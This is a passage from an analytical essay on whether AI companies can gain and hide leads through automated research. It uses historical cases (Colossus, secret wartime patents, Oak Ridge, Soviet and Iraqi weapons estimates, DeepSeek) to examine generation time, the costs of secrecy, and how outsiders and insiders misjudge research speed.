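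Tasks that only people can do set a similar limit. If people have to do 10% of the work and get no faster at it, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however many AI workers the company runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better AI. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more research, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Only capability gains raise the limit. If the human share falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to twenty.

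*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that extra AI workers become less valuable the more they outnumber the people whose help they need. Automating more of the easy work may therefore do little to speed up a company. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation could overcome such obstacles, but say there is no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

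Training takes time even if AI does all the work. In the models discussed so far, improvement is continuous, but in practice a company has to finish improving one system before that system can help build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one cycle of this feedback loop takes the generation time.

Ord illustrates the difference with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, but only because the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that if that time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite by any date, no matter how much each generation improves on the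 last.

The generation time determines how many rounds of improvement a secret lead is worth. A company four months ahead is one generation ahead if each takes four months, and four generations ahead if each takes one month. Today's large training runs take long enough that a lead of a few months might allow only one or two full rounds of training. Developers can fit in more rounds of improvement by other methods, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, but nobody knows how far they can take these methods. A legal waiting period could also set a minimum generation time. Patel describes a proposal by Amodei to bar companies from using a new model to develop a better one for an initial 60 to 90 days.

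Ord expects an explosion, if there is one, to start at a human pace, speed up as the generation time falls, continue at a high but steady rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and slow down as AI approaches some limit. If a rival follows the same path four months later, the capability lead will grow only while progress is speeding up. If progress then holds steady at ten times the human pace, the lead will stay at 40 months of human-pace progress. Near the limit, it will shrink as the follower catches up. The lead could last if the two companies' systems stall at different levels. Ord thinks this is possible because weaknesses in the AI that starts the process might stop it early.

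Neither the leader nor its rivals could reliably predict how far the acceleration would go. Ord shows that rising growth rates, such as 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, are compatible with very different futures. A company that saw its own research speed up might keep the acceleration secret in the hope of a decisive lead, then reach one of these limits soon afterwards.

### When rivals speed up too

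Several companies are automating their research. Their accelerations cancel out for the calendar lead, but the capability lead still grows, as the earlier examples show. Ord lists this widening gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind among the dangers of self-improving AI, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The objection is stronger if rivals can progress faster than the leader did at each level. They may know which approaches worked, hire people who used them, or own more chips. If, as Cotra assumes, labour and computing power matter equally, a follower with 25% more computing power for research, and correspondingly more AI researchers, would improve its methods about 25% faster than the leader did at the same level. If the rest of its progress sped up by the same amount, it would close a four-month lead in the 16 months of the earlier example.

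Secrecy deprives the follower of some help. *Beware delaying public deployment* counts the help a released model gives rivals as perhaps the biggest drawback of public release. The post still tentatively favours release, because keeping the best models private concentrates power and leaves society less time to react. A rival unaware of the leader's acceleration may also see less need to hurry, as the Soviet Union did before Hiroshima.

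But a company that keeps its lead secret also can't use rivals' reactions to its products to judge how fast they are moving. Two companies could each believe they had a secret six-month lead while hiding equally good models. Neither would be ahead, but both might take risks to protect the lead they thought they had.

### What a capability lead can achieve

A large lead in capability doesn't automatically give its owner power over rivals. At the end of 1948 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet the Soviets were midway through an eleven-month blockade of West Berlin. By the end of 1949 the Americans had about 170 bombs and the Soviets had barely begun to build them. The gap in numbers was larger than ever, but the United States had not been willing to use its bombs to stop the Soviet program.

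AI might be more useful in this respect because its owner can use it in many ways short of war. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. An attacker with much better AI might find weaknesses in thousands of systems before their owners could repair them. A company could use such AI to persuade important decision-makers or outcompete other businesses.

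They also give reasons to doubt that such a lead would be decisive. AI may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it can do most other things. New technologies require experiments, special materials and sometimes official approval, and better reasoning cannot always speed these up. Rivals may copy the most important capabilities, and some advances, such as better software security, may favour the defender.

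Whether a lead in time or in capability matters more depends on the task. If a leader with a calendar lead of four months needs two years to build a new kind of factory, a follower may have time to catch up before it opens, even if the leader's designs are far better. An operation entirely in software may need only a week, so the capability gap matters more. Better AI could also speed up construction, but the factory would have to be built in less than four months to open before the follower reached the level of AI that designed it.

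## What secrecy costs the side that keeps it

When a company hides its research to protect a lead, outsiders can't build on the work, so the company misses the inventions that might have followed. Its own staff work more slowly if they know only part of what they are working on. Mistakes go unnoticed for longer when few people can look for them. The company also gets no credit for its achievements and has to ask for trust that it could otherwise have earned with evidence.

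### The ten Colossus machines

Germany's high command encrypted its radio teleprinter messages with a machine that had twelve wheels. Once the codebreakers at Bletchley Park knew the pattern of pins on each wheel, they still had to find each wheel's starting position for every message. Five of the wheels had about 22 million possible combinations of starting positions. In late 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte worked out how to test two of these wheels without the other three, which left only 41 × 31, or 1,271, combinations to try first. For each combination, the codebreakers had to go through the whole message and count how often it agreed with the output of the wheels. The highest count indicated the most likely starting positions.

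This was far too much counting to do by hand. Colossus read the message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and imitated the wheels with electronic valves, about 1,600 in the first machine. Each pass through a 5,000-character message took a second, so 1,271 passes took about 21 minutes. Later machines tested five positions at once, which cut the time to just over four minutes. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) reports that by March 1944 the first Colossus was processing about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each of the older machines, which had to keep two tapes in step.

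After Germany surrendered, Max Newman, the mathematician whose section ran the ten machines, proposed keeping two and salvaging the counters and tape readers from the other eight for computer research. The head of Bletchley Park agreed, and the remaining parts went back to the Post Office to be scrapped. Flowers burned the drawings under orders. British intelligence adapted the two surviving machines to other work and may have used the last one until about 1961.

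The computer scientist Brian Randell asked the government to declassify Colossus in 1972. The Prime Minister's office refused but promised an official history, which would also be secret. The government released captioned photographs of the machine on 20 October 1975. *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980) gave the first full account, based on interviews with the people who had built and used the machines. A 500-page wartime report on the codebreaking came out only in 2000, which may be why Silicon UK's *GCHQ Releases Unseen Photos Of WW2 Colossus Computer* dates the machine's disclosure to the early 2000s. Much of the archive was still classified on the machine's 80th anniversary in 2024, according to The Record's *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer*.

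### Whether secrecy cost Britain a computer industry

A column in The Yorkshire Post makes the common complaint that Britain dismantled Colossus and made Flowers keep silent, while the United States shared the technology of ENIAC, an electronic calculator that first ran in late 1945 or early 1946, and built an industry on it. Haigh and Priestley quote the philosopher Jack Copeland, who goes further. He imagines eight Colossus machines in public hands in 1945 and suggests that the internet might have arrived "a decade or more earlier".

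Colossus would have been a poor starting point, however. It could not store a program, and its wheel circuits could imitate only the German cipher machine. One of its users showed that it could multiply, but this took too much rewiring to be worthwhile. Newman, who was about to start a computing laboratory, wanted Colossus mainly for its parts. After the war, the Americans turned down the offer of one and asked for one of the slower, more adaptable machines instead. *Tommy Flowers*, a post to a mailing list for historians of computing by someone who had co-written an earlier paper on Colossus, likens the machine to a configurable signal processor, which would help explain why Flowers did not move into computing.

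Britain also built computers quickly without it. The Manchester "Baby", the world's first electronic stored-program computer, ran its first program in Newman's laboratory on 21 June 1948, according to Copeland's *Colossus*. Cambridge's EDSAC was running by May 1949, and Randell (2023) says the first practical stored-program computer began work that year. Ferranti delivered a commercial version of the Manchester machine in February 1951, weeks before the US Census Bureau accepted the first UNIVAC. British companies later lost most of the market, but by then everyone had known the principles of the stored-program computer for years.

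Much of the knowledge survived in people's heads. Newman could not tell the engineers in Manchester about Colossus, but he knew that a machine with thousands of valves could run reliably. Alan Turing, who had worked at Bletchley Park, designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. Gordon Welchman, another Bletchley veteran, went to the United States and taught the MIT electrical engineering department's first course on digital computers. *Colossus*, a retrocomputing forum post, argues that enough skilled people and momentum remained to establish two major British laboratories. Some of the skilled people owed little to Bletchley Park. Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, who built the Baby, came from radar research, and Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge learned about the latest American designs at a course in Philadelphia in 1946.

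The most useful lesson other engineers could have learned from Colossus was that large electronic machines work. ENIAC, with about 18,000 valves, showed this publicly in February 1946, two years after Colossus broke its first message. Britain probably lost part of a two-year head start through secrecy, a much smaller loss than that of a computer industry.

The loss of credit is easier to establish. Histories of computing left Colossus out for thirty years. Even at the Post Office's research station, group leaders who had given up staff and laboratory space for the project did not learn why until the 1970s. *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013) quotes Randell describing the builders as "so modest and so bloody brilliant".

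Secrecy also left mistakes uncorrected. In 1980 Randell thought that no American codebreaking machine of Colossus's time had matched it in size or complexity, and nobody could correct this until more records came out. According to Haigh and Priestley, several wartime projects combined fast electronics with rapid reading of stored messages, and Colossus was not the most ambitious of them, though it was by far the most useful. They also reject the popular story that Flowers built the first machine with his own money and without the support of Bletchley Park's managers.

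### Secret patents in the Second World War

One machine can't show how secrecy usually affects later invention. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) provides better evidence. It studies a wartime law that let the US Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret. From July 1940 the office issued about 11,200 orders, covering inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. An applicant who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison and had no way to appeal. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders.

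Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents and found records of 8,475 other secret patent applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. Officials picked the more important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would be misleading. The secret patents eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations from later patents as typical patents from the same field and year.

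Gross therefore used the filing dates, because an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 became public within months. In an invented example, secret patents filed in 1940 are 5 percentage points less likely than open ones from the same field and year to be cited at all, and those filed in 1945 are 5 points more likely. If officials were equally selective throughout the war, the longer secrecy reduced the chance of a citation by 10 points.

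Across all patents, Gross found no such effect. But among applicants who had no wartime research contract with the government, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions that followed within three or four years and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work rather than prevented it. The citation record is incomplete because patents did not have to print citations until 1947, but Gross saw a similar pattern when he traced how later patents used new words from the titles of secret ones.

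The owners' losses could last longer. When the patent office made a larger share of a company's applications in a field secret, the company was more likely to stop patenting in that field until at least 1960. Most of this effect came from small companies and those without research contracts. They may have stopped inventing in the field or only stopped applying for patents. Some inventions also reached the market late. About 10% of the new chemical terms in ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues of DuPont, a chemical company. Almost none of the new terms in secret patents appeared there in 1944 and 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

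The orders apparently achieved their purpose, since new terms from secret patents became much more common in books only after 1945. They did the least harm to contractors, who had a customer for their inventions and could ask permission to share them with military suppliers. Like the contractors, an AI company can profit from a training method without publishing it, so it may lose less from secrecy than the small inventors did, although outsiders still can't improve the method.

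### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Hiding a program's purpose from its own workers limits leaks, but it can hide a danger from the people nearest to it. Workers at Oak Ridge were learning to separate uranium-235, the explosive kind, and most did not know what it was for. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that they kept getting their measurements of its purity wrong, so the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, over the Army's objections. Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way.

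The Army knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium atoms. In water, perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, to explain the danger. Feynman found that Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not another stack on the other side of the wall. The remedy was to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to keep the boxes apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics. Feynman insisted that they couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after five minutes. The plant's engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations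 and began to redesign the plant.

Feynman's account is a good story told years afterwards, but the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms its outline, that he went to Oak Ridge to help the staff with safety. Nobody can say how likely an accident was, because Segrè saw the problem in time. But Segrè was there only because the measurements had gone wrong. Without that second failure, the people who understood slow neutrons might not have seen the plant until it was full of purified uranium.

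Feynman also ran a group at Los Alamos that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had recruited bright young men with engineering ability and told them nothing about what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months, nine times the previous rate. They worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. When they found a mistake, for example, they recalculated only the ten or so cards around it while the full deck kept moving through the machines.

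Knowing the purpose may not explain the whole ninefold increase. Feynman had just replaced a manager who had become so fascinated by the machines that he neglected the work. The group also learned to run two or three problems at once, though its members might not have looked for such methods if they still hadn't known what the numbers were for.

People can work hard on a secret project if they trust that it matters. The workmen who wired Colossus put in long overtime without knowing what it did, and Flowers once invited Newman and a high-ranking officer in uniform to show the workmen that their job was important. But they were following a finished design. AI researchers usually have to improve a method, and to do that they need to know what it is for.

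Secrecy can also waste whole projects. Flowers's group helped with a wartime device that located aircraft by sound. He had known about radar since 1937 and realised that the device would probably be obsolete before anyone finished it, but he was not free to tell the others.

### What closed AI labs lose

Google DeepMind has made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, according to Nolan, that the lab had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

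Secrecy makes commercial sense. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, which helped a competitor overtake their company. A current researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". But publication also brought improvements from outside. In 2022, for example, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published FlashAttention, a faster way to run transformers that developers across the industry adopted. A lab that had kept the transformer secret would have had to find such improvements by itself.

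A six-month publication delay is short compared with the wartime patent orders but longer than the three or four months by which open-weight models trailed the best public ones in 2026. By the time a paper appears, competitors may already have found the method or moved on to a better one.

DeepMind may also have lost staff because of its limits on publication. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. Zeki Data, which compiled the figures, thinks the publication rules may have weakened the lab's appeal to people who care about research. Current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the prospect of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI before those companies went public. Both companies keep important methods secret too, and they gained many of the people DeepMind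 lost, so publication limits are unlikely to be the main cause.

The harm from withholding safety research is harder to see. If DeepMind finds a weakness in an OpenAI model and doesn't disclose it, OpenAI has to find it independently and may release the model before doing so. If five labs each spend ten months of a researcher's time on the same flaw, they spend 50 months in total on a finding that one lab could have published after ten months. There seems to be no good public estimate of this duplication, and making one would require the labs to open their unpublished records.

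Labs can share some results without revealing how they train their models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published results from its own safety tests of the other's models. Some duplication is also useful, because a second team that has not seen the first team's answer may catch an error in it, but only if the two eventually compare results.

The same obstacle would make any mistake in METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed harder to find. Because of the redactions, the people best placed to notice one are staff at METR and Anthropic, who have already seen the evidence.

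### Replacing outsiders with AI

A company with enough AI workers could reproduce part of an outside research community internally. It could give thousands of them a new method and ask them to improve it, apply it to other problems and look for faults. It could also tell them all the purpose of the work, as Feynman did for his group, without fearing that one would leave for a competitor. As automation grows, secrecy should therefore cause fewer missed inventions and less delay in internal work.

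Copies of one model are weaker reviewers than outside critics because they can all miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing an error. If ten reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if something in a model's training leaves it unable to notice 30% of errors, even a million copies will find at most 70%. The errors they miss may include ones that an earlier copy introduced.

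The company could add some variety without revealing its work by running other developers' open-weight models on its own computers. But any trained on the company's outputs may share some of its models' blind spots.

Faster research also produces more errors to catch. Suppose a company's researchers produce 100 results a month, 5 of them wrong, and internal and outside critics together catch 80% of the errors. One error a month gets through. If AI workers produce 1,000 results a month with the same error rate, and internal AI reviewers catch 90% of the errors, five get through, even though the reviewers catch a larger share. Some of those errors may go into the training of the model that does the next month's research.

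## Surprise and error in estimates of hidden programs

Outsiders also make errors when they estimate what a hidden program has achieved. In the twentieth century, American analysts missed some well-advanced programs and feared others that barely existed. People judging an AI company from outside could likewise think its research is moving much faster or slower than it is.

### Programs that were further along than analysts thought

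In October 1946, American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) points out that their later estimates became more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949. The Soviets tested a bomb five days later, about ten months before the analysts' earliest possible date.

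In November 1990, just before the Gulf War, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated program, according to the presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study*. After the war, international inspectors found a program with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections, thought in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq had been only 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. That estimate is uncertain too, because only 8 of the 70 uranium separators planned for the main plant were running when the war began, and Davis and Kay did not know whether the Iraqis could have made all 70 work as designed.

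### Programs that were less advanced than analysts feared

During the Second World War, Americans believed that the German bomb project was well ahead of their own (Houghton 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). But German researchers had become pessimistic about a bomb by mid-1941. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, they were still trying to achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, Allied investigators at the University of Strasbourg found strong evidence in November 1944 that the German project had failed.

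The "bomber gap" of the 1950s began partly with a 1955 air display, in which the Soviets seem to have flown the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, after allowing for aircraft that were not ready to fly, inferred that the Soviets might have 40. Estimates from 1955 to 1957 projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviets never had more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. U-2 photographs of aircraft factories helped analysts correct the error by 1958.

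By then they had begun to fear a "missile gap". In August 1957 the Soviets tested a missile that could reach the United States, and that October they launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The table gives successive American estimates of how many such missiles the Soviets would have ready by mid-1961. The figures come from Garthoff, the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the corrected estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

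| When analysts made the estimate | Whose estimate | Missiles or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agencies jointly | up to 500 |
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | 140–200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | about 50 |

The true number was four. Satellite photographs closed most of the gap in 1961, but even the corrected estimate was too high.

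In October 2002, American agencies estimated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, had mobile factories for biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no mobile biological weapons factories, no substantial chemical stockpile and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991.

### Assuming that a rival works as you would

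Analysts used the American bomb project as a timetable for the Soviet one. It was a poor guide because the Soviets had help from stolen information, published American accounts and German scientists, and they knew that a bomb would work.

The analysts also thought that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. Yet an informant at the German plant that made distilled calcium reported that it was sending the Soviets 30 tons a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. That much calcium could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts discussed the calcium in a June 1947 report, but they trusted their geological estimates more and concluded that the Soviets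 did not have enough ore to use it. Steury writes that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

In Iraq's case, experts overlooked a method that their own countries had abandoned. The main Iraqi plant was to separate uranium with large electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had done before the United States turned to more efficient methods. Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, and nobody restricted the sale of the necessary parts. Modern electronics also let the machines run more of the time. Experts who judged the method by its performance in the 1940s underestimated what Iraq could do with it.

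An outsider assessing an AI company could make the same error by treating one company's route to automated research as the only one. For instance, if they learned that Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents, they might conclude that a rival with 3,000 has automated much less, even though the rival's agents could be more capable or be used for the few tasks that matter most.

Assumptions about a country's general ability can mislead too. Houghton explains that analysts of foreign science had to infer a nation's chance of building a particular weapon from its overall scientific talent. Germany had discovered fission and built the first jet fighters to enter service, so a German bomb seemed likely. Observers can similarly credit a famous AI laboratory with a secret breakthrough it has not made, while giving little attention to a less prestigious one.

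### What silence is worth

Analysts in 1990 saw no coordinated Iraqi bomb program and inferred that a weapon was years away. By contrast, the missile-gap analysts decided, according to the CIA's history, that a lack of firm evidence of Soviet missile sites did not mean there were none. That was reasonable at the time, because they could not effectively watch the vast areas where the sites might be, but it did not justify assuming that those areas contained missiles.

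The less of the evidence observers would have seen if a program existed, the less they learn from finding none. Suppose the Soviets had 20 missile complexes spread evenly across the likely areas. Analysts who could see only 5% of those areas would expect to find one, so they would learn little from finding none. Analysts who could see half would expect to find ten. In September 1961, the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas and knew of only five confirmed or possible complexes, so they could dismiss the highest estimates.

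A pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959 caused a similar dispute. Air Force analysts thought the Soviets had stopped testing because the missile worked and they were already deploying it. Analysts at the CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems, and Garthoff writes that by 1961 the evidence favoured their view. Analysts could not tell from the pause alone which explanation was right, because either would have led to one.

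Outsiders see very little of what happens inside most AI companies. If a company publishes no measurements and admits no evaluators, a lack of news about acceleration is weak evidence that its research is moving at the old pace. If evaluators with access like METR's examined the company's records and found no speedup, that would be much stronger evidence.

### Worst cases and institutional interests

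General Groves thought he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry, unless he had positive knowledge to the contrary. "Any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous," he recalled, as the Nuclear Museum quotes him. This makes sense as a planning rule because overlooking a Nazi bomb would have been far worse than hurrying unnecessarily. But a planner can prepare for something with a 10% chance of happening without believing it is likely.

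Cold War analysts often blurred that distinction. Garthoff says they leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. They rarely considered that the Soviet Union might build more weapons in response to American ones. Similarly, an AI company that overestimates a rival's secret progress could cut its own safety tests to catch up, which would give the rival a reason to do the same.

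A cautious assumption does not even guarantee an early warning. In a covering note to the July 1949 estimate of the Soviet bomb, Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, explained that the estimate assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly because military planners prioritized being safe. The estimate still put the earliest possible bomb too late, in mid-1950, because the analysts had been cautious about Soviet engineering but had misjudged the uranium supply.

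The Air Force, whose share of the defence budget would grow if the Soviets had many missiles, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This suggests that institutional interests affected the numbers, but the services also had different experience and may have honestly disagreed. The lowest estimates happened to be the most accurate, but in another case, a service with an interest in low numbers might underestimate a real threat.

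An AI company looking for investors may want its research to seem fast, while one that would cross a threshold in its own safety rules if its research doubled in speed may want to seem slower. Outside critics can have interests too, such as attracting donations or drawing attention to a danger they have predicted. These interests don't settle who is right, but a statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interest.

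### From one mistake to its opposite

The American agencies that had missed Iraq's program before 1991 were determined not to miss it again. The WMD Commission thinks their suspicion was a reasonable starting point, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. But analysts came to presume that Iraq had such weapons and to require evidence that it did not.

Analysts also interpreted contrary evidence as a sign of deception, so practically no evidence could disprove their theory. Iraq was buying strong aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought it wanted them for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But when the Iraqis said that the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

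Nearly all the information about mobile germ-weapons factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The Commission points out that a stream of reports from one source can look like confirmation. It found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, so their own methods were enough to produce a serious error.

People watching AI companies could overcorrect in the same way. METR's assessment of Anthropic revealed that the company's research was probably moving faster than its public statements had suggested. Someone who felt misled might then decide that every company is hiding an acceleration. They would dismiss a reported modest speedup as a cover story and find silence suspicious, so either response would strengthen their belief.

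### Western reactions to DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people in the West went from underestimating the company to overestimating it within days. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

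Before then, many people had expected American restrictions on chip exports to keep Chinese developers well behind, much as analysts in the 1940s had relied on the shortage of good uranium ore. The restrictions made chips scarce in China, but this also gave DeepSeek a strong reason to use its chips efficiently.

Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek had reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time to train V3, R1's base model, which comes to about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many commentators compared this with the billions that American companies were spending, but DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. Investors were therefore reacting partly to a misunderstanding of the figure, which they had overlooked when it became public in December.

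Others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding its real resources. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could not talk about them because of the export restrictions. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Both claims could be true, because a company can own far more chips than it uses for one training run. But Wang's explanation, like the cover story about the Iraqi tubes, accounted for the lack of public evidence by assuming concealment.

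Dario Amodei argued that month that V3 was no cause for alarm and could be explained without a hidden supply of chips. He wrote that the cost of training a model to a given level had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older. On that trend, a model several times cheaper than those was due about then. Amodei ran a competing company and used the same essay to argue for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But outsiders could check his explanation against the costs of earlier models. The best open-weight models were still a few months behind the best closed ones in late 2026, which fits his account better than the idea that American companies had lost their advantage.

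### Why insiders misjudge their own speed

Employees know far more than outsiders about their company's research, but they can misjudge its speed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their speedup at about 12 times, while METR estimated the company's progress at about twice the old rate. Cotra's calculation can reconcile the two figures, but some of the difference may come from how employees interpret the question.

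*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines an earlier figure, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported from staff use of Mythos Preview. Redwood Research found the figure ambiguous. It might mean that AI is as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It might mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth less because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate one another's work. Or it might mean only that the tasks employees did this week would have taken four times as long without AI.

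The last of these can greatly exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a researcher uses AI to write ten small programs in one day, when each would have taken a day by hand. The work would have taken ten times as long without AI. But if only two of the programs were worth a day of the researcher's time, and the other eight were minor conveniences, the researcher has gained little more than two days' worth of useful work.

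The post's author guessed, with low confidence, that the gain from Mythos was equivalent to everyone working about 1.55 times as fast at everything, but thought that well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the gain were fourfold, the author would have expected full automation of coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

The post also gives a formula for converting such a gain into a faster pace of AI progress. It assumes that better methods account for two thirds of progress and growth in training compute for the rest. If employees work X times as fast, with the same computing power for experiments, then

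pace of progress = ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓

A fourfold gain makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a gain of about 5.3 doubles its pace. The twelvefold gain that the staff estimated would make it almost three times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which by this formula takes a gain of less than four. On this reckoning, the staff overestimated their gain by a factor of three.

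But the exponent is uncertain, and the author considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, where progress depends more on experiments and less on labour, a gain of 12 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same speedup that METR's figures imply. So the staff may have been roughly right about themselves, but nobody can tell without better evidence on how much research depends on labour.

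Companies can also misjudge how much their employees' speedups accelerate overall progress. In the same document as the fourfold figure, Anthropic estimated that AI would double the pace of its progress only if the gain were about ten times larger than it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. The required gain is 5.3-fold by Redwood Research's formula and about 8-fold by the author's reading of a model from the AI Futures Project. An insider who overestimated personal speedups but thought a 40-fold gain was necessary could still be surprised by how soon the pace of progress doubled.

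The feeling of working faster is unreliable too. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the experiment is weak evidence of their value in late 2026, but it still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR cited its earlier research on such surveys when it criticised Anthropic's February staff survey, and also objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the company's framing of the questions.

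Redwood Research would prefer an outside organisation to survey staff at several companies and publish the exact questions. The author would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of "speedup" than from a representative sample. Such employees would confuse those meanings less often, but people who have thought a lot about AI forecasting may also have unusually strong views about how fast AI is improving.

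### A rate has no test day

Most analysts of weapons programs asked whether a device existed or when one would. The Soviet test in August 1949 gave a definite answer, and inspectors in Iraq could count the separators. AI acceleration is a rate, and no single event reveals it. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR still thought the true figure for acceleration could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

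The missile gap is a closer precedent, because analysts were trying to estimate how quickly a force was growing. But the size of the force was a definite number, and satellites eventually let analysts count launch sites. If one outsider thinks a company's research is moving 1.3 times as fast as before and another thinks it is moving three times as fast, both could still believe they were right a year later, because they could disagree about which models to compare or how much of the improvement came from AI.

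Like a calendar lead, an error in dating represents more capability when progress is faster. Suppose outsiders think a company will reach some level of AI ability six months later than it does. At the old pace, they underestimate its models by six months of ordinary progress, and at four times that pace, by 24 months. Analysts took almost four years to correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap, but an error about AI could do its damage in a small fraction of that time.

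### Making an estimate that can fail

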